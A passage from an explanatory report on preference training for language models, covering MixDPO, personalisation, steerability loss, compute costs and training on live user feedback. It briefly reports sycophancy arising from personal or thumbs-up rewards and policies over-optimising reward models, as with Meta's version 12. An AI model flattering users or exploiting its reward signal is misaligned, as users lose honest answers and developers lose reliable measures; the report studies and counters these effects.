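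Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, focus on how strongly people prefer one response to another. DPO uses the same β for every pair. MixDPO treats β as a random draw from a distribution $p(\beta)$, which it learns along with the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MixDPO}} = -\log\, \mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim p(\beta)}\big[\sigma(\beta \Delta)\big]$$

Here Δ is the same difference in log ratios as in MODPO. Training remains offline and takes 2% to 10% longer than DPO, depending on the type of distribution.

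Imai and colleagues tested it on two datasets that record information about their raters. PRISM has more than 1,500 raters, with details such as age, gender, education and employment, and a profile of each person's values. The raters judged responses during conversations, some with no set theme and others about values or controversial subjects. Community Alignment covers several languages and cultures, with prompts chosen to bring out differences in cultural values, though the experiments used only its English part. A third dataset, HH-RLHF, has no such information and served as a comparison.

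The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred each model to its supervised starting model, for two types of distribution.

| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
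| HH-RLHF, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The paper's main result is an 11-point gain on PRISM. The gamma version was much worse than DPO on HH-RLHF, and on Community Alignment every Pythia model lost to its own starting model more often than it won. The log-normal version is the safer choice, with gains of up to 8.5 points and no decreases.

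On PRISM, MixDPO also widened the gap in log probability between preferred and rejected responses for demographic subgroups. This is weaker evidence, because a smaller typical β can widen these gaps by itself. Ordinary DPO tended to produce smaller gaps for education groups with few raters, which an average over all pairs doesn't show.

MixDPO doesn't separate Ines's taste from Tom's. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that it models how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is. Suppose β is 0.02 half the time and 0.18 the other half, which averages 0.1. For the 60–40 vote on rhyme, the optimal odds are then roughly 65 to 1, slightly more lopsided than DPO's 58 to 1. If the policy strongly favours rhyme (Δ = −20 on Tom's pair), MixDPO corrects it only a quarter as strongly as DPO would. Because the method assumes everybody shares the same ranking,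 a firm minority preference can look like a weak one.

### Learning one person's taste

A reward model for every user would need far more labels than most people will ever give. A common compromise is to learn a shared set of qualities from everyone and a few personal weights for each user:

$$r_i(x,y) = w_i^{\top} \phi(x,y)$$

Here $\phi$ lists the response's qualities and $w_i$ contains user $i$'s weights. The model has to learn the qualities because raters don't label originality or clarity separately.

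This is possible only if users differ enough. In the example with three poems, Ines's weights make the strange poem 0.21 worse than the plain one, while Tom's make it 0.31 better. If the model has learned both people's weights, it can solve two equations to find that the strange poem is 0.7 more original and 0.6 less clear. If both people weighted the qualities equally, the model could learn from their choices only that the strange poem was 0.05 better overall, which would also be true if it were 0.1 more original and equally clear.

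*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) turns this into a general condition, that users' weights vary along every quality that could change which response is best for someone. If the condition holds, a simple online learner's total loss stays bounded however long it runs, and the number of labels needed offline grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. If it fails, every online learner in a broad class has a total loss that grows at least logarithmically with time. This lower bound grows slowly, so the theorem doesn't show that personalisation is useless without diversity.

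The theorem assumes a fixed set of users, labels tagged by user, and a clear favourite response for each person and prompt. It doesn't cover close calls, which are common in matters of taste. Kang tested the theory only in simulations. The online simulation had 10 users and ran for 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 comparisons per user. Losses became rare well before the end, but a real user might rate only a few dozen answers. Once the model has learned the shared qualities, a new user needs to provide fewer labels because it only has to learn that user's personal weights.

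Results with real models are mixed. Kang cites several papers in which personalised methods did better, and another in which a single shared model often matched or beat them.

Better data would make personalisation more accurate but also more intrusive. A file that links someone's age and job to their choices on controversial questions is sensitive, and so are model weights that predict those choices. Recording whether someone likes rhyme carries little risk, but a developer would need a much stronger reason to keep a record of their preferences about politics or religion.

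Some methods infer what the user wants from the prompt instead of using a profile. A-IPO infers the intention behind a request and rewards responses that match it. It raised win rate by up to 24.8 points on a benchmark built by the same team. In one of its examples, a question asks which drink probably caused Ali Khalid's liver disease, and the model is meant to infer a cultural background from the name. Such an inference may be wrong about the person even if it is right about most people with that name.

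Personalisation can also give people what they like rather than what helps them. If a user nearly always chooses praise over honest criticism, a policy trained on that user's choices is likely to be even more sycophantic than one trained on pooled votes, which include votes from people who prefer honesty. A developer could let personal weights change an answer's tone and form while keeping a shared reward for accuracy.

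### Leaving the choice to the user

A user who asks for an unrhymed poem states a preference that the model can't learn from preference pairs pooled across users. The model doesn't need a profile of the user, and other users' answers don't change. Someone who asks for praise also knows they are getting it because they asked. But asking only works if the model can still write what its training made unlikely, such as an unrhymed poem after training that favored rhyme.

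In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) show that training can weaken this ability, which they call steerability. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models to favour one end, then told the models which end to favour when answering. They counted a question as steerable only if the model could follow instructions in both directions.

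The models were highly steerable at first, but as training continued, they increasingly gave the trained answer whichever side the instruction asked for. This happened with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF, and in both DPO and RLHF a weaker KL penalty made it worse. The models also became less steerable on topics that weren't in the training data. Free-form answers were affected later, so some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words.

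Refusal explained only a small share of the failures. In most cases the models could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view. Dierking and colleagues took Llama-3.1 models whose steerability had fallen to near zero and trained them only to match answers to views. Steerability on new questions rose above 90%, and the models mostly kept their trained default. Some of that gain may come from practice with similar wording, because the recognition and steering prompts were almost the same.

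The experiments don't show whether PPO or DPO preserves steerability better, because they tested DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1. The RLHF version also calculated rewards for the listed answers directly instead of sampling text. Most runs used unanimous labels, which real raters rarely provide. But a reward model can produce nearly unanimous labels if it always marks the majority's favourite as the winner.

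Many users won't state a preference, so the default still matters. Dierking and colleagues propose choosing a target mix of views, $q$, and penalising the policy for departing from it. If ordinary RLHF would produce the mix $p$, then with a penalty of strength κ the best policy produces

$$p^*(s) \;\propto\; p(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + \beta}$$

for each view $s$. Take the divided crowd, a 60–40 target and β at 0.1. A penalty of 0.1 lowers the share of rhymed poems from 98% to 90%, and a penalty of 0.9 lowers it to 68%. The relative probabilities among the rhymed poems stay the same, so the policy still prefers the better ones.

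The practical version works online and uses language models to judge which view each sampled response expresses. In two preliminary tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it moved the mix of views on one cultural scale towards the target while a reward pushed the model to one side of another scale. Dierking and colleagues haven't yet tested whether it preserves steerability. The developer also has to choose the target. Matching the raters' mix of views, matching the users' mix or splitting evenly would each favour different people.

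## What does each method cost, and how do developers combine them?

For a model with 8 billion parameters, PPO needs about 288 GB of memory for its four networks, GRPO 160 GB and offline DPO 144 GB. When answers are long, most of the computing power in online training goes to generating them. New human judgements are a separate expense, and most training runs use none. The developers who publish their training recipes in detail run DPO first, then online training.

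### Memory

Training a network takes far more memory than using it. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, counts 16 bytes per parameter when training uses the usual mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks down the same total.

| Stored for each trained parameter | Bytes | For 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 | 16 GB |
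| Gradient | 2 | 16 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 | 32 GB |
| Running averages for the optimiser | 8 | 64 GB |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB |

A frozen network needs only the first row. If every network has 8 billion parameters, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value function | Reference model, reward model | 288 GB |
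| GRPO or online DPO | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 160 GB |
| Offline DPO | Policy | Reference model | 144 GB |

These totals leave out the intermediate values that training stores for each token and the memory needed to generate responses. An H100, a common training chip, has 80 GB of memory, so even offline DPO needs at least two of them.

Going from PPO to GRPO saves 128 GB of memory because it removes a network that is being trained. Going from GRPO to offline DPO saves only another 16 GB. Offline DPO can save more by calculating the reference model's probabilities once, before training, and then unloading that model. GRPO can also save more, since it needs no reference model if the developer drops the KL penalty. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes how training for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used a frozen copy to calculate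 this penalty. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) says that training for its successor did not use one.

A large reward model can cancel the memory saving. One with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB even when frozen, which would bring GRPO for the 8-billion-parameter policy to 284 GB.

Lanchantin and colleagues point out that DPO also has the advantage of processing only two responses per prompt in each training step, while GRPO processes the whole group. But online DPO still has to generate the whole group to select the best and worst responses.

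### Time spent writing responses

*WildTrace* (2026) repeated the later training stages of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The DPO stage made one pass over stored responses on eight GPUs. The GRPO stage that followed ran for 450 steps and required generating eight new responses per prompt.

With a reasoning model, writing the responses takes most of the computing. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, 20 machines wrote responses and 8 did the training, and those 8 spent 75% of their time waiting. *Olmo 3* estimates that writing took five times as much computing as training, but these figures imply ten times. In one typical run, each step took about 1,000 seconds, including 125 seconds of training.

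Uneven response lengths cause part of the delay. Responses averaged 14,628 tokens and could reach about 32,000, so waiting for the longest response in every batch would waste up to 54% of the writing capacity. The Olmo team therefore started a new response whenever one finished, and updated the writing model's weights in the middle of responses. These changes and some other engineering raised the speed from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second. Because of the mid-response updates, two versions of the policy may have written different parts of one response, so the training is slightly off-policy.

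Poems and everyday chat take much less compute. Meta's chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger answer in 50 to 65 tokens on average (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*), less than a two-hundredth of the Olmo average. A model that reasons at length before writing a poem loses this advantage.

Semi-online DPO reduces the waiting by updating the model that writes responses only once every several training steps. All the prompts between two updates go to the same version of that model, so many machines can answer them at once. Suppose a batch of responses takes 1,000 seconds to write, because one is very long, and 125 seconds to train on. Ten strictly online steps take 11,250 seconds. If the writing model is updated only every ten steps, ten times as many machines can write all ten batches in 1,000 seconds, and training takes another 1,250, for a total of 2,250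 seconds. The amount of text stays the same. In Meta's experiments, semi-online training lowered scores little or not at all on AlpacaEval and more on one version of Arena-Hard.

### Fresh responses or fresh judgements

In the comparisons so far, "online" meant generating new responses, but *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses the word to mean asking for new preference judgements during training. Either can happen without the other.

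| Arrangement | New responses | New human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO on a fixed dataset | No | No |
| PPO, GRPO or online DPO with a fixed reward model | Throughout training | No |
| Offline DPO, repeated on newly labelled pairs | Between rounds | Between rounds |
| PPO with a regularly retrained reward model | Throughout training | Between rounds |

Most PPO runs belong in the second row because having people judge every response is usually infeasible, as *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) explains. In one of Meta's WildChat runs, even one human comparison per prompt at each step would have required 48,000 comparisons, or 800 hours of work at a minute each, and training would have had to wait for the raters at each step.

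Labelling in rounds is a compromise. New labels can correct a reward model that became unreliable as the policy improved, but *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that collecting them repeatedly is slow and expensive.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic tried this by having crowdworkers compare responses from its best current policies. It added these comparisons to its older ones, trained a new reward model, used PPO to train a new policy, and repeated the process. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Anthropic and the developers of Meta's Llama 2 typically did this weekly.

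Anthropic also ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter models, each trained with PPO on about 44,000 comparisons. The first model's comparisons were all older data. The second model's were an equal mixture of older comparisons, comparisons of responses selected by a reward model, and comparisons of responses from retrained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. Both policies wrote fresh responses during training, so the improvement came from the difference in human comparisons. The test covered only helpfulness, and it doesn't show how much the retrained policies contributed by themselves.

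Later rounds of preference data are harder to learn from. Anthropic's final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of the older response pairs but only 67% of the pairs from retrained policies, probably because good responses are harder to tell apart. Anthropic also showed crowdworkers responses from several versions of the policy, which restored some of the variety that training removes.

Developers can check for over-optimisation more cheaply, without collecting new labels. Anthropic split its comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. It used one model for PPO and the other to test the resulting policy. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the test model scored the policy lower than the first model did, a sign of over-optimisation. The check can miss mistakes that both reward models share.

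### How quickly labels age

Nie and colleagues tested Meta's reward models on labels from later months. For "recorded" labels, annotators judged the last response in an existing conversation. For "live" labels, they chatted with the model and chose between two responses at each turn. The table shows how often the reward model's judgments matched theirs.

| Newest training labels | Type | September 2024 | October | November | December |
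|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Recorded | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| December | Recorded | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |
| September | Live | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| December | Live | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

Within a month, the September reward model was about as accurate as chance on live chats. Adding newer labels restored its accuracy there without reducing its accuracy on the old labels. Ageing labels explain only part of the drop, because a reward model has an advantage on batches that supplied some of its training data, and the product was also changing. Even so, offline DPO on the September pairs would depend on those old judgements too.

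Nie and colleagues also tested whether having three people label each pair is worthwhile. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair agreed with unanimous annotators 71.0% of the time, compared with 70.9% for one trained only on unanimous labels. Single labels therefore worked as well for training, at a third of the labelling cost per pair. The extra labels were more useful for testing, because accuracy measured against single labels barely changed with training. However, testing only on unanimous pairs leaves out the cases where Ines and Tom disagree.

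### What published models do at each stage

The four models below all start with fine-tuning on example answers, followed by DPO and then online training.

| Model | Signal for open-ended chat and writing | Safety prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | GPT-4o's ratings, used for DPO | Not in online training |
| Olmo 3 Think | Larger model always wins in DPO; score from a judge model in online training | Fine-tuning and DPO |
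| Olmo 3 Instruct | As for Think, plus DPO pairs judged by GPT models | Fine-tuning and DPO |
| Meta's chat characters | Mainly a reward model trained on annotators' choices | Fine-tuning and DPO |

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that GPT-4o rated responses for OLMo 2 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The online stage then used only mathematics problems and instructions that a program could check, so any training in what makes a good poem came earlier.

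The DPO stage of Olmo 3 Think used 200,000 pairs of responses, including over 40,000 prompts from WildChat. Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred response, and a much smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote every rejected one. Nobody compared the responses, so even when a prompt asked for a poem, the larger model's poem was automatically preferred. This assumes that the difference between a strong and a weak model teaches something useful, which seems correct for reasoning. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, DPO on such pairs raised the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 72.9, while fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone lowered it to 64.5. But the assumption doesn't cover matters of taste, such as whether a reader would prefer a poem that rhymes.

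About a fifth of the prompts in Think's online stage were general chat. For open-ended prompts, Qwen3 32B scored each response from 0 to 1. The Instruct model was trained similarly, with about 260,000 DPO pairs, some of them from multi-turn conversations.

*Olmo 3* reports results for the 32-billion-parameter Think model after each stage. The last column shows results for a version trained for about three times as many online steps.

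| Test | Fine-tuning | DPO | Online training | Longer online training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO improved chat performance, but that gain had disappeared by the end of training, even though the online reward included the judge's scores. Safety improved most in the online stage, which had no dedicated safety prompts. The loss in chat didn't occur in every model. The 7-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score rose slightly in the online stage, from 50.6 to 52.1.

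The Olmo team also tested whether including DPO helped. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 74.1 with DPO followed by online training, 72.7 with DPO alone, and 71.9 with online training alone. But this was a single run, and most of the ten benchmarks tested knowledge, reasoning and coding, so it doesn't show that the same order is best for creative writing.

Meta used DPO to make small fixes for urgent safety and style problems. The company wanted people to keep using its characters, and most of the progress toward that goal came from online training.

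### Training on live user feedback

Users provide far more feedback than paid raters, at little extra cost. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system from Chai Research, which runs a chatbot app. The company trained a reward model on signs of engagement in real conversations and used it to reject low-scoring replies before users saw them, leaving the language model unchanged. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer.

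Meta went further and retrained the model itself. It produced 15 versions of its chat characters between January 2024 and April 2025, using conversations with real users from the public launch onwards. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement in week-long trials with randomly chosen users. The trials measured breadth, roughly how regularly people used the characters, and depth, how much active users used them.

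In one of these trials, a model trained with GRPO had 1.5% higher breadth than one trained with online DPO from the same starting point and data. Another trial kept the method fixed and changed only the source of the training prompts. Taking them from recent conversations instead of conversations with earlier versions of the model raised breadth by 1.6% and depth by 10.6%. Using recent conversations therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between GRPO and online DPO.

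Nie and colleagues decided against using thumbs-up ratings as a direct reward. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or wishing them good night, so training on these ratings would have encouraged flattery, as happened with GPT-4o. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up to a final answer but not to the clarifying question that led to it. Meta took its main reward from paid annotators and used predicted ratings, along with predictions of whether the user would reply, only to help select examples for fine-tuning.

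This reward could fail too, as it did with version 12. The reward model scored version 12's responses higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from users, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. In the live trial, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that they had over-optimised the reward, and afterwards aimed to keep win rates under the reward model below 65%.

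Live conversations can also feed a model's habits back into its training. In one experiment, Meta hid all emojis from the reward model, yet the policy's average emoji count rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per response in 120 steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the policy copying the style of earlier turns.

Higher engagement doesn't necessarily mean people are better off, and it doesn't settle disagreements about taste. Meta's models of user behaviour used the conversation and the response as inputs, but not the user's identity, so they pooled different users' tastes.

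### What closed developers don't disclose

Outsiders know much less about how companies train closed models. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes that the open-source community lacks full access to the data and training details behind the PPO results for Claude and Llama 2. Nie and colleagues say the same of the methods behind the companion chatbots Character.AI and Replika. Their own paper reports engagement only as percentage changes.

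An outsider who knows only that a company used PPO therefore can't tell whose preferences trained the reward model, how the company handled disagreement between raters, or whether PPO was the best choice. A company may keep a method because its software already supports it or because it works well on mathematics, but neither reason is much evidence that the method works well on poems.
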